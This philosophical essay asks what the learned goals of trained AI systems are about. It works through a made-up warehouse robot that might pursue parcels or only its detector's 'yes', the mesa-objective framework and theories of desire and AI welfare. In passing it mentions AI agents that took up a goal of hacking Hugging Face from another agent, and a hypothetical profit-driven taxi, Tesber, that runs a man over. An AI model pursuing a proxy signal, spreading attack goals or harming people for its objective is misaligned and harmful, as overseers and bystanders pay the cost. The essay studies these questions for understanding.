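# The intentionality of learned objectives: what the goals of trained systems are about

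## What it means for a goal to be about something

Intentionality is the property of being about something. A belief that it is raining is about the weather. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a person's desire for a mosquito to go away is about the mosquito and its possible departure. Despite its spelling, the word has no special connection with intending to do things.

Some trained machine learning systems appear to pursue goals, and it is often unclear what those goals are about. This matters in practice because a system can behave exactly as its designers hoped throughout training while its goal is about something else, and the difference then shows in its behavior when circumstances change.

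Consider an invented case, a parcel robot in a warehouse. Its engineers want it to carry parcels to a mat by the door. They hang a camera over the loading bay, and the robot steers by the camera's images. They also write a program that examines each image and outputs "yes" when it judges that a parcel lies on the mat. A "yes" earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. When a delivery succeeds, events follow in this order:

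1. A parcel lies on the mat.
2. Light travels from the parcel to the camera.
3. The camera records an image.
4. The program outputs "yes".
5. The training computer stores a reward of 1.
6. The training algorithm changes the numbers inside the robot's controller.

Suppose a robot learns to deliver parcels reliably to a mat, where a program outputs "yes" when it detects a parcel. The record of deliveries can't show whether the robot's goal is about parcels being on the mat or about the program's output, because the two occurred together throughout training. If someone lays a life-sized photograph of a parcel on the mat and the program outputs "yes", the robot still has work to do if its goal is about parcels, but none if its goal is about the output. The robot may also have no goal at all, only well-practised movements. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between nearer and farther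 links in such a chain the distality problem. The closely related disjunction problem is the difficulty of saying why a state is about parcels and not about parcels-or-photographs.

### Absent objects and different descriptions

Franz Brentano brought intentionality into modern philosophy in 1874, when he wrote that every mental phenomenon "includes something as object within itself". He called this feature intentional inexistence, a phrase that Crane, in *Brentano's concept of intentional inexistence*, complains has been misread, particularly by analytic philosophers. Brentano also raised the puzzle of how people can think about things that don't exist. Cleopatra could not have kissed Caesar unless Caesar existed, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* points out, the Greeks worshipped Zeus and Ponce de León searched for the fountain of youth. Brentano concluded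 in 1911 that only the thinker has to exist, so thinking of something is at best "quasi-relational".

This is the normal situation for goals. While the robot crosses the floor, no parcel lies on the mat, and if the battery fails, none ever will. The object of a goal is whatever would have to happen for the goal to be fulfilled. It cannot simply be whatever is acting on the system's sensors at the time, because a delivery that hasn't happened yet cannot cause anything.

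A state can also be about a thing under one description and not another. The stock example comes from the logician Gottlob Frege. Ava sees Hesperus and believes that it is shining. She does not believe that Phosphorus is shining, because she thinks "Phosphorus" names a different planet, but both names refer to Venus. Frege explained such cases by distinguishing the thing a name refers to from the way the name presents it. The same is true of desires. A person may want to meet whoever wrote an anonymous letter but not want to meet their neighbour, without knowing that the neighbour wrote it.

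The parcel robot's case is a little different, since a parcel on the mat and a "yes" from the program are two events, not one event with two names. A better comparison is another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" apply to the same animals but differ in meaning. Likewise, "a parcel is on the mat" and "the program outputs yes" were true on the same occasions throughout training, but they are different conditions, and the photograph satisfies only one of them.

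### Descriptive and directive content

Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the difference between beliefs and desires with a shopping list. A customer shops from a list while a detective follows and writes down what the customer buys. The two lists may match word for word. If the bag holds margarine where the customer's list has butter, the customer has made a mistake in the shopping. If the detective's list has butter, the detective has to correct the list. John Searle later called this a difference in "direction of fit". Beliefs are supposed to fit the world, and desires are satisfied when the world comes to fit them.

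Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, calls the detective's kind of representation descriptive and the customer's kind directive, and defines both by function. For Millikan, a thing's function is roughly what earlier things of its type did that explains why the type kept being reproduced. A directive representation has the function of guiding the mechanisms that use it so that they bring about its satisfaction condition. It need not succeed often, or ever. The desire to square the circle is directive even though it can't be satisfied. A descriptive representation, by contrast, needs its condition to hold already if it is to perform its function in the normal way. My belief that there is an umbrella in the closet can help keep me dry in the way beliefs are supposed to only if the umbrella is there.

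Some representations both describe the world and direct action. A hen's food call brings her chicks running, and it works properly only if there is food where she stands. Millikan argues that because the call leads straight to action, the chicks need no separate belief about food and desire to eat, and no reasoning to combine them. A simple parcel robot might similarly contain a signal that varies with the position of the mat and turns the wheels accordingly. This signal would carry information about the mat and direct the robot there without a separate record of a goal.

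Many states shape behaviour without representing anything. When a motor neuron in the spinal cord fires, a muscle contracts, but Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, classes the firing as a trigger. On Ward's account, a state is a directive representation only if it can help to bring about a particular outcome through different behaviours. A state in a monkey's premotor cortex can qualify if it leads the monkey to grasp an object from different starting positions, using whichever fingers the object requires. In the parcel robot, a state that always produced the same turn of the wheel would be a trigger, while one that led to a delivery by carrying, pushing or taking a detour round a pallet would be a candidate for a goal.

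However, Ward's test does not settle what the candidate is about. Every route that gets the parcel onto the mat also makes the program output "yes", so the robot reaches both outcomes flexibly.

### Original and derived intentionality

Ink on a page can be about a dog, but only because people use the marks that way. Many philosophers say that writing has derived intentionality, which comes from the original intentionality of the people who write and read it. Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, applies the same idea to computers. Searle imagines being locked in a room with batches of Chinese characters and a set of English rules for matching them by shape. If the rules are good enough, the answers look like a native speaker's, yet Searle understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program is never sufficient for intentionality, and that the intentionality computers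 seem to have is in the minds of their programmers and users. On this view, we talk of a thermostat perceiving the temperature because our tools are extensions of our purposes.

If that is right, the parcel robot's goal is about parcels because its engineers think of it that way, and there is nothing further to discover. But this answer doesn't help predict what the robot will do, because the engineers' purposes are the same whether it ignores the photograph on the mat or goes looking for more photographs. Whatever would make those two robots behave differently is in the robots themselves, whether or not we call it intentionality.

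Daniel Dennett rejects the sharp distinction because he thinks original intentionality is itself a product of natural selection. Coelho Mollo and Millière give a more specific reply in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). They ask how the vectors inside a neural network, which are just lists of numbers, could refer to anything without a human interpreter. The worry goes back to Stevan Harnad, who compared a symbol-processing computer to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the internal states of some language models do refer to things, particularly in models that developers have adjusted with human feedback, because those states then stand in the right causal and historical relations to the world. They do not claim that the models understand anything. Their argument also concerns reference in general, and a network could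 have a state that refers to parcels without having any goal about them.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) dismisses as an old reflex the idea that only the human operator can have a goal. When an AI agent books the wrong flight, the operator asks what the agent was trying to do. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face, and they got that goal from another AI agent, not a human. Someone who shares Searle's view could trace the goal back to the people who built the first agent, but it is hard to see which of them gave it that goal. The paper also acknowledges that we still lack definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough to measure them in an AI system.

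### How training changes a system

The robot's controller is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations with many adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in images and outputs motor commands. Before training, the weights are more or less random, and so are the robot's movements.

In supervised learning the trainers have a correct answer for every input. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, describes the image classifier AlexNet, which assigns a probability to each of 1,000 categories. A loss function compares this output with the correct label and produces a single number, which is higher the worse the output is. The training algorithm then works out the gradient, that is, how the loss would change with a small change in each weight, and moves all the weights a short way in the direction that lowers it:

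w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here w stands for the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient, and η for a small number that sets the step size. Training repeats this step over very many examples.

Nobody can write down the correct motor command for every moment of a parcel robot's day, but reinforcement learning doesn't require this. After each action, the algorithm receives a reward, a number that doesn't indicate what the right action would have been. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Barto defines the system's policy as the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to increase the return, which is usually the sum of future rewards R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

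Since most of the robot's movements earn nothing immediately, many algorithms also learn a value estimate, V(s), which predicts the return from state s onwards. They correct it with the temporal difference error:

δ = R + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the prediction before the action, R is the reward that follows, and V(s′) is the prediction from the new state. Barto (2007) explains in *Temporal difference learning* that the method moves each prediction closer to the next one. Sutton, who introduced these methods in 1988, stressed that they can learn from the ordinary sequence of sensory input without a teacher. Butlin gives a version for the value of an action in a state that works the same way.

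For example, suppose γ is 0.9, every estimate starts at zero, and each update moves an estimate by half the error. In state A the robot holds a parcel on the far side of the bay, in state B it holds the parcel beside the mat, and delivery ends the run.

| | Error, A to B | New V(A) | Error, B to delivery | New V(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second run | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
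| After many runs | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |

On the second run, the step from A to B earns no reward but still produces a positive error, because it leads to a state from which reward followed before. This is how credit passes back along the route. A common type of algorithm uses the same error to change the policy. A positive error makes the action just taken more likely in that state, and a negative error makes it less likely. By the last row, each delivery still earns a reward of 1, but the estimates already predict it, so the error is zero and the weights don't change.

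### What the reward number does

The training algorithm uses reward to strengthen or weaken behaviour. Reward appears in the update rule, which runs on the training computer, and is not among the robot's inputs, which are images. The update rule does not require the finished network to represent the reward number, just as a muscle can grow through exercise without representing the exercise. A network could come to represent reward, for instance if the engineers gave it the number as an input, and training does at least fit the value estimate to future reward. Whether reinforcement learning tends to produce systems that pursue reward is disputed, and the fact that the engineers used reward to train the robot does not settle the question.

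People use the word "reward" loosely, which makes this harder to see. It may mean the particular numbers that the computer produced during training, and only these changed any weights. It may also mean the mathematical function behind them, which assigns a number to every possible image, including millions that the camera never took. When engineers say that their reward "captures" delivery, they hope that this function agrees with what they want. The claim that the robot wants reward is about the robot's own goal, and it is too vague to test as it stands. Such a robot might aim to keep a certain memory location at 1, or to get a "yes" from the program, and these goals would lead it to do different things. "Loss" has the same range of uses.

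### Three senses of "objective"

The usual vocabulary for these distinctions comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which begins with the example of a bottle cap. The cap has a purpose because a designer shaped it to keep water in, but it has no goal because it is not searching for ways to do so. Butlin similarly says that AlexNet has the function of classifying images but does not pursue any goal.

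Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the base objective from the mesa-objective. The base objective, or training objective, is what the training process uses to select between possible systems. For the parcel robot, it is the return computed from the camera program's outputs. The mesa-objective is the criterion that the trained system itself uses to choose between possible outputs. By their definition, a system has a mesa-objective only if it searches internally through options and scores them against an explicitly represented objective. That condition is demanding, and they were unsure whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent goals. "Learned objective" is a broader term for whatever a trained system pursues, with or without search.

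A system's behavioural objective is the goal that its behaviour suggests. More exactly, it is what would be recovered by perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from behaviour a reward function that would explain it. Even a system as simple as the bottle cap has a behavioural objective, which is to behave exactly as a bottle cap does. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) adds that behavioural measures depend on the definitions of "goal" and "agent" that the researcher starts with. Looking inside the network also requires assumptions about what the internal states mean.

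Hubinger and colleagues illustrate how the objectives can differ with a maze in which every door happens to be red. The training reward is 1 for reaching a door, so an agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things earn identical rewards until someone puts them in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. By then training is over and the weights are fixed, so the training objective no longer influences what either agent does. Likewise, the warehouse engineers could delete the camera program the day after training ends, and the robot would keep moving exactly as before as long as the camera kept supplying images.

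## What a trained system needs in order to have a goal

A thermostat switches on the heating when a room gets cold, and the parcel robot turns its wheels when the mat comes into view. Both responses usually lead to something useful. If only the robot has a goal, some difference between them must explain why. Several philosophers look for that difference in how the two came to behave as they do.

Fred Dretske worked out an influential version of this idea in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). For Dretske, an action is behaviour that thought governs, and an agent is anything that performs actions. Butlin restates the theory as three conditions that a type of behaviour has to meet:

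1. Internal states of a certain type correlate with some feature of the environment.
2. The system learns to produce the behaviour when it is in a state of that type.
3. It learns this partly because those states correlate with that feature.

Suppose a bird's visual system enters a particular state when red pellets are in view. While exploring, the bird pecks at a few pellets and finds them palatable, and a connection forms between the visual state and pecking. If the state had occurred whether or not pellets were there, pecking in that state would mostly have brought no food, and the connection would probably not have formed. Before the bird learned this, the state only carried information about pellets, but now the bird uses it as an indicator. For Dretske, this use makes the state a representation of red pellets, or even a belief that red pellets are there.

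The third condition is needed because a thought can cause something without its content mattering. A soprano's high note may shatter a glass, but the meaning of the words she sings plays no part in that. In the bird, by contrast, the state now causes pecking partly because of its link to the pellets.

Daniel Dennett asked why the connection has to come from learning, when evolution or a designer could have set it up just as well. Butlin answers that without this requirement, far too many things would count as agents. The scarlet gilia, a plant that Dretske discusses, has flowers that change colour at the height of summer, so something inside it must correlate with the season and cause the change. Few people would call the plant or a thermostat an agent. Butlin grants the requirement, while admitting that there is more to say in its defence. In 1993 Dretske concluded from it that genuine artificial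 intelligence is impossible, because an artificial thing can't be a product of learning.

### Why an image classifier passes Dretske's test

Neural networks do learn, which creates a different difficulty. During the training of AlexNet, the image classifier from the previous section, some pattern of activations comes to correlate with pictures of pandas. Because of this correlation, training favours weights that turn the pattern into a high probability for "panda". AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, but it has only a function, as a heart does, and having a function does not make something an agent.

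Butlin attributes the problem to the kind of learning. AlexNet's output has no effect on which picture it gets next, but a reinforcement learner's actions partly determine its next input. To do well, the reinforcement learner has to learn how to reach situations where more reward is available.

In Butlin's sense, an entity has goals if and only if it is an agent. Butlin counts an entity as an agent if and only if it produces some of its outputs selectively, through a process that includes learning and is sensitive to instrumental value. To be sensitive in this way, the process must be influenced by information about how outputs change later inputs, and it must have the function of promoting some kind of feedback over a whole episode of interaction.

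The Deep Q-Network shows how a system can meet this requirement. It learned to play Atari video games from screen pixels, with the game score as its reward. It estimates Q(s, a), the total discounted future reward to expect from taking action a in state s, and picks the action with the highest estimate. Suppose that in some game, firing now earns 1 point and nothing afterwards, while moving left earns nothing immediately but leads to a screen where firing earns 10. If later rewards are discounted by a factor γ = 0.9 per step, the estimates settle at 1 for firing and 0.9 × 10 = 9 for moving left. The network moves left because doing so has led to more points later on, even though its training never labeled left as the correct action.

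A system doesn't need to represent what its actions lead to in order to have a goal. In a method called Monte Carlo control, the system plays many complete episodes, records how much reward followed each action in each state, and averages the results. It never stores which state came next, but the next state still affects how much reward follows. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, counts this as enough, and argues that ordinary reinforcement learners satisfy plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency. Other systems learn a model of their environment and use it to look several steps ahead before acting. Butlin argues that these systems can do something that may reasonably be called acting for reasons.

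Some systems in reinforcement learning textbooks don't meet the requirements for having a goal. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best learns from reward, but pulling a lever doesn't change the machines it faces next, so its actions have no effects on later inputs that it could exploit. A planner that works out the best route from a map supplied by its programmer exploits such effects but hasn't learned anything.

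### Copies, frozen networks and language models

Suppose engineers record which action the trained DQN takes on each screen and use these pairs to train a second network by supervised learning. The copy could play just as well, but on Butlin's account it has no goals, because its training only matched outputs to labels. The original moves left on a given screen because that move led to points later in the game, whereas those points affected the copy only through the labels the original produced.

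After engineers freeze a trained network's weights, it can no longer learn, but Butlin still counts it as an agent if its past learning explains its outputs. The frozen DQN still moves left because doing so used to lead to points, so it is still an agent. Someone who defines agents by their ability to learn would disagree. Butlin's reasoning also implies that a network becomes an agent gradually, as learning comes to explain more of what it does.

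A language model trained only to predict text fails the condition. In training it predicts the next word of an existing text and then gets the real next word, whatever it predicted, so training couldn't have taught it to exploit the effect of its outputs on its later inputs. That effect appears when people later use the model to write, since each word it produces becomes part of its input, and this can make the model look as if it is working towards something. Some translation systems compare several whole sentences before committing to one, but Butlin doesn't count this as agency either, because they don't choose the sentences for their effects on later inputs.

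Butlin (2022) mentions reinforcement learning for language models only briefly, as a way to get better responses to prompts. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) describes other uses, including agents that write proofs and computer code. Butlin therefore doesn't say what his condition implies for models trained on long tasks, and any conclusion about them has to be inferred.

A model being trained to fix software might open a file, edit it and run some tests. The file's contents and the error messages enter its input as it works, and it receives a reward of 1 if all the tests pass at the end. Opening the right file brings no reward by itself, but training strengthens that behaviour because it helped make the final reward possible. This looks like a clear case of sensitivity to instrumental value, even if the algorithm credits every step of a successful episode with the final reward, because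 Monte Carlo control is similarly crude and Butlin accepts it. Such a model would have goals in his sense, at least to the extent that this stage of training explains its outputs. Its grammar and much of its knowledge come from text prediction, so both stages will help explain any particular output.

Butlin's condition has an awkward consequence when developers collect one model's successful transcripts and train a second model to predict them word for word. Like the supervised copy, the second model has no goals by this condition if it received no reinforcement learning of its own, even if it fixes the same bugs by the same steps.

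### Swampman

Donald Davidson imagined a more extreme version of this problem, in which lightning strikes a swamp and produces, by chance, an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks home and talks to Davidson's friends. It has never learned anything, so on any theory that requires a history of learning it is not an agent, at least not yet. The equivalent for the parcel robot would be a file of random numbers that happened to match the trained weights exactly. The robot would deliver parcels just as reliably with those numbers, but on such a theory it would have no goal.

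Many people take cases like Swampman to show that history can't be what matters, but Butlin thinks the historical account's verdict on Swampman is correct. One alternative is to define action by what goes on in a system at the time, such as reasoning about what to do. AlexNet and DQN both do very little of that, yet they produce their outputs for very different reasons. Their learning histories distinguish them, and also show what DQN has in common with systems that do reason ahead.

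This reply seems right as a defence of a certain kind of explanation. The trained robot turns towards the mat because turning that way led to deliveries, while the accidental robot does so only because its weights happened to take the same values. But the reply doesn't help predict what either robot will do next. Since their weights are identical, anyone sharing a warehouse with the accidental robot should expect it to behave just as the trained one would. History helps with prediction by providing evidence, usually very good evidence, about what is inside a system, but it adds nothing here because we already know the weights are the same.

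The requirement could be loosened to let functions come from intentional design as well as from learning or evolution. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (Altehenger, Menges and Schulte, 2024) points out that most philosophers who ground mental states in functions will allow this. Otherwise an android with the same behavioural dispositions and information processing as a human would have no desires. The looser requirement might let the supervised copy have a goal, because its makers wanted it to play well. Swampman would still not qualify, because nobody designed him, and the thermostat would qualify again unless some other condition excluded it.

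### A standard of success is not the object of a goal

Butlin's account rests on much the same idea of function as Millikan's. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood, so a heart works well or badly according to how well it pumps blood. But not everything that persists because of its effects has a function. A leak in a gas hose may persist because the gas poisons anyone who comes to repair it, but poisoning them is not the leak's function. Following Nicholas Shea, Butlin holds that natural selection and learning from feedback are the right kinds of process to give things functions. On this account, a system trained by reinforcement learning works well as a whole when its actions contribute to greater reward over an episode.

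This account explains why a robot's actions can go well or badly, but not whether a photograph of a parcel would satisfy the robot's goal. A robot whose goal is about parcels and one whose goal is about the program's "yes" could have received the same rewards throughout training, in which case the account would apply the same standard to both. That standard doesn't imply that either robot is aiming at reward, just as the heart's function doesn't imply that hearts want to pump.

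Butlin says the account is not meant to describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or for an animal to act in a goal-directed way rather than out of habit. Some theories use a system's history to determine exactly what an internal state is about, but they need further principles to do so.

### When a goal is a desire

We readily say that a chess program has the goal of winning, but we are more hesitant to say that it wants to win. Whether wanting requires more than having a goal depends on what a desire is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most widely held theories explain desire in terms of action. In Robert Stalnaker's version, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true.

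The requirements for having a goal are not hard to meet. Altehenger and colleagues describe Tesber, an imaginary self-driving taxi whose main goal is profit. Tesber finds a man lying in a narrow lane at night, calculates that stopping would take time and that nobody will find out, and runs him over. They argue that Tesber plausibly has an intrinsic desire for profit, meaning one that doesn't depend on a more basic desire. They also argue that if we denied that Tesber has real beliefs because, for instance, it can't express them in language, we would probably also have to deny that human infants and most animals have desires.

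Warren Quinn's Radioman is a standard counterexample to action-based theories. Radioman turns on every radio he comes across. He gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. He has only the disposition to turn radios on, and it seems wrong to say that he wants them on.

Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's reward theory, set out in *In Praise of Desire* (2014), avoids this result. On their view, to desire something intrinsically is to treat it as a reward, where a reward is whatever triggers a certain kind of learning. In one of their examples, Juan is learning to dance. His partner steps forward, he steps back, and she smiles. If his brain responds to the smile with a positive learning signal, the signal strengthens the connection between seeing her step and making his own. Juan then desires the smile, or something it stands for, such as her approval. He has this desire even when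 he is asleep, because his brain is still organised to produce the signal if she smiles. Radioman's brain produces no such signal when a radio comes on. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, notes that one could imagine a modified Radioman whose brain does produce it, but only for radios, and that it is fair to wonder whether the theory could deal with him.

Altehenger and colleagues conclude that, if the reward theory is right, many reinforcement learners have desires. Their example is a game character that a human player trains with feedback. On this theory, the character desires positive feedback. The theory seems to offer a way to determine what a desire is for, which Butlin's account lacks.

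It is less clear how the theory applies to the parcel robot. Only the camera program registers a successful delivery as a reward, and it is part of the training setup, not the controller. If we count the program and the training algorithm as parts of the robot, the robot has a reward system, though we still have to determine whether a "yes" represents a parcel or anything that looks like one. If we leave them out, the controller has no reward system and therefore no desires. Either way, the robot should have no desires once training ends and the engineers remove this machinery, even though it behaves exactly as before. The question hardly comes up for people, because human brains don't normally stop learning. For a frozen network, the reward theory and Butlin's account of goals have different implications.

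Pober's own objection concerns timing. A reward system tracks both the reward it is receiving and the reward it expects, much as the temporal difference method uses both R and V(s). Arpaly and Schroeder identify desires with the reward being received. In one example, Homer remembers loving Milky Way bars as a child, and his mouth waters as he unwraps one, but it is far too sweet and brings no reward. The original theory implies that he didn't want it. Marge is disgusted by the thought of frog legs, tries them out of politeness and loves them, so the theory implies that she wanted them all along. Arpaly and Schroeder could reply that people are often wrong about what they desire. Perhaps Marge always liked things that taste like chicken and didn't know that frog legs do.

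Desires are supposed to cause action, so they must occur before we get what we want. In a 1992 experiment by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues, monkeys got apple juice if they pressed the left lever when a light blinked. At first their dopamine neurons fired when the juice arrived, but once the monkeys had learned the task, the neurons fired when the light blinked. Since only the expectation of juice comes early enough to make the monkey act, Pober identifies desires with states of the system that predicts reward.

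Arpaly and Schroeder had rejected this option because predictions are true or false and desires are neither. Pober thinks this objection relies on a mistaken view of desire. The argument from timing seems the stronger of the two, at least if a desire has to be a state of the reward system. In *Why Hunger is not a Desire*, Butlin (2017) offers a competing theory that sharply distinguishes desires from basic drives, such as the drive for food. Butlin considers this distinction an advantage over Schroeder's theory.

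### Whether language agents have desires

On one popular theory, someone's life goes well to the extent that their desires are satisfied, so an AI system with desires might have a welfare of its own. *AI Wellbeing*, by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, argues that some existing systems plausibly have welfare.

Their main examples are language agents, in which a program repeatedly calls a language model and stores the results. In 2023 Joon Sung Park and colleagues built a simulated town called Smallville with 25 characters, each a language agent with a written backstory and a file of memories. The program prompts the language model to rate how important the memories are, draw general conclusions from them and plan the character's day. One character started with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party and went round the town inviting people and asking what activities they would like.

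According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, this is enough for the character to have a desire on most theories, because it is disposed to act in ways that tend to bring the party about. If desires have to be internal representations that cause behaviour, the character has those too, stored as English sentences in a file. They acknowledge that someone who defines desire by the detailed workings of human psychology, or by a disposition to feel pleasure, might disagree.

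Butlin replied in *The agency in language agents*. As the abstract on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers' work, explains, it is not obvious that these systems are agents at all, since they choose what to do by querying a language model. According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of lecture slides on the dispute, Butlin concludes that the Smallville characters are agents, because their memories and reflections let them learn which actions serve their goals. But he denies that they have desires, and uses Radioman to show that a state can combine with beliefs to produce action without being one. He adds two conditions:

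- The system must use the state in practical reasoning, so that its choices are subject to a standard of success in serving its objectives.
- It must acquire and revise its desires through processes that tend to make them fit together, as when people give up a desire after repeated frustration.

The characters fail the second condition because their designers wrote their goals, and the characters don't revise those goals when they reflect on their memories. Whether they meet the first condition is harder to judge, because a language model trained on text might be reasoning about how to hold a party, or it might be predicting what a person with that goal would do next.

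This is again an inference, but if reinforcement learning on long tasks rewards a model for carrying out whatever task its prompt describes, it is much more plausible that responding to a stated goal with suitable actions is one of the model's functions. A shared reward signal might also make the model's goals somewhat more coherent during training. But if its weights then stay fixed, frustration and success during use can change its desires only through what it keeps in its memory files.

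The written goals also don't directly settle the question of content. The sentence "You want to hold a Valentine's Day party" has derived intentionality, like any other writing. It describes what the character is supposed to want, but not what the network does with the sentence.

Some philosophers hold that only genuine attraction, not a bare disposition to act, contributes to welfare, which might exclude cases like Radioman. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that an agent might be genuinely attracted to an action when it reaches the action by reasoning from its basic goals, in which case language agents could qualify. Butlin's second condition is stricter because it also depends on how the agent acquired its basic goals. It isn't obvious whether this condition is necessary for desire or just typical of human desires. We might say that a person who woke up with a new and firmly held ambition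 already wanted to achieve it that morning.

Others reject the argument for different reasons. *Are current AI systems capable of well-being?* (2025) argues that the leading versions of the main theories of welfare do not imply that current systems have welfare. Veit, in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, argues that nothing can be good or bad for a system unless it is sentient, meaning that it can have experiences that feel good or bad.

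If Veit is right, neither having a goal nor receiving reward would be enough for welfare. In a 2026 talk, *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin considers what valenced experiences would require besides consciousness. He proposes that a state must pick out something present or imagined, such as an action or a stimulus, and motivate behaviour that treats it as good or bad. The state may also need to feed into further processing rather than cause action directly.

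An ordinary reward signal does not meet this description, because it arrives only after the network has processed the input. The signal could play a different role in a system that receives past rewards as inputs. The network that scores board positions in AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, is a better candidate, because its scores influence which moves the program considers, even after training has ended. DQN's estimates of each action's value are more like feelings of motivation, since they are the end result of its evaluation.

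Language models also appear to contain representations that evaluate things and affect which tasks the models choose and whether they detect errors. Butlin's slides attribute these representations more to the model's portrayal of a character than to reinforcement learning. If so, we would have to ask, as we did about the party in Smallville, whether the preference belongs to the network or to the character it is writing.

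## Which link in the causal chain a goal is about

If the parcel robot has a goal, that goal might be about parcels, the camera's images, the program's "yes" or the reward, and we need a principle for choosing among them. Philosophers have spent far longer on a parallel question about perception, using a frog as their standard example.

When a frog sees something small, dark and moving, its visual system produces a signal and its tongue shoots out. In a pond, the object is usually a fly. If an experimenter flicks a dark pellet past the frog, it snaps at the pellet too. Most of us would call this a mistake, but it is one only if the signal means something like "fly" and not "fly or pellet".

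The simplest theory of content, on which a state represents whatever causes it, leaves no room for mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. Because a fox caused her belief, the theory has to include foxes in what the belief is about. Joan then believes that a cat or a small fox is there, which is true. This is the disjunction problem. Jerry Fodor made it harder by supposing that in a frog's pond all flies are small, dark, moving things and vice versa. Snapping at flies is then exactly as useful as snapping at small, dark, moving things, and nothing in the frog's history seems to favour either description.

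The distality problem arises even if the frog never meets a pellet. The fly reflects light, the light forms an image on the retina, and cells in the retina fire. All of these help cause the frog's signal, so a theory that mentions only causes can't explain why the signal is about the fly and not the image. With people, it seems obvious that someone who sees a chair across the room represents a solid object and not the light coming from it, since otherwise they wouldn't walk over and sit down.

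The causal chain for a goal runs forwards. The robot's wheels turn, the parcel reaches the mat, the image changes, the program outputs "yes" and the reward follows. The distality problem for goals is to say which of these effects the goal is about. The disjunction problem arises at a single link. Even if the goal is about something reaching the mat, it might be about parcels only or about anything that looks like a parcel from above.

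Suppose the engineers find two patterns of activation in the robot's network. One, the parcel signal, appears when the image shows a parcel on the mat. The other, the delivery state, keeps the robot carrying, pushing and steering round pallets until the parcel signal appears. Fodor, Dretske and Karen Neander mainly offer theories of descriptive states like the parcel signal. Their theories bear on the goal because the parcel signal is the delivery state's test of success. It is therefore natural to think that the robot is trying to bring about whatever the signal represents.

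### What causes the signal

Fodor's own answer, in *Psychosemantics* (1987) and later essays, is that a thought is about cats if cats cause it and anything else that causes it does so only because cats do. Foxes make Joan think of cats only because they look like cats. If cats stopped causing the thought, foxes would stop too. But if Joan bought glasses and foxes no longer fooled her, cats would still cause it. Fodor calls this asymmetric dependence. It requires no history of learning or evolution, so even Swampman could have thoughts about cats.

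The rule seems to imply that the robot's parcel signal is about an appearance rather than about parcels. Parcels trigger the signal by looking like brown boxes. If the warehouse switched to green packaging, real parcels might no longer trigger it, while photographs of the old ones still would. So the signal's connection to parcels depends on its connection to the brown-box appearance, and not the other way round. Fodor replies to this kind of worry that we can recognise a cow in indefinitely many ways, so our thoughts about cows don't depend on any particular appearance. But the robot has only its camera images. Critics also ask what makes the fox connection depend on the cat connection, unless we already know that the thought is about cats.

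Dretske's conditions for agency require a system to learn to use a state partly because of what the state correlates with. His theory of content adds that the state represents what it has the function of indicating. In his strict sense, a state indicates a condition only if, given suitable background circumstances, the state's occurrence guarantees that the condition holds. A state therefore can't indicate something false, but it can misrepresent by failing to indicate what it has the function of indicating.

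Dretske saw that appealing to a state's function does not settle what the state represents. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north and so down into mud that contains little oxygen, where they thrive. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can lead them up into oxygen-rich water, which kills them. If the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free mud, this looks like a mistake, but if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they have worked correctly. Adding a light sensor wouldn't settle the question, because the bacteria might then be detecting "magnetic north or dim light".

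In 1986 Dretske proposed that a creature's states have determinate content only if it can learn any number of new ways to detect the same distant thing. Its states then couldn't be about any fixed list of nearer cues. Once engineers freeze the robot's weights, it can't learn new cues, so it fails this test. During training it might learn to use a touch sensor as well as the camera, but training would reinforce the new cue because it went with a "yes". However many cues the robot learned, they would all lead to the "yes" as well as to parcels. Philosophers also dispute whether open-ended learning solves the distality problem at all. The requirement seems to imply that creatures with only innate senses can never misperceive anything, and Dretske later appears to have dropped it as a general condition.

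Neander's theory is more closely tied to how the senses work. It holds that a sensory state represents whatever the system was selected, by evolution or learning, to respond to by producing that state. A frog's visual system can't respond to how nutritious something is, so it can't have been selected for doing so. The frog's signal would therefore represent something small, dark and moving. By this standard, a frog that snaps at a pellet hasn't misperceived it, although a brain-damaged frog that snaps at an experimenter's hand has misperceived the hand.

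Neander adds an asymmetry to exclude the light and the retinal image. Selection favoured frogs that responded to certain images because that was a means of responding to the objects, not vice versa. Some critics doubt this addition fits the rest of the theory. Schulte thinks it does, but argues that it gives the wrong contents in some cases, perhaps including smell.

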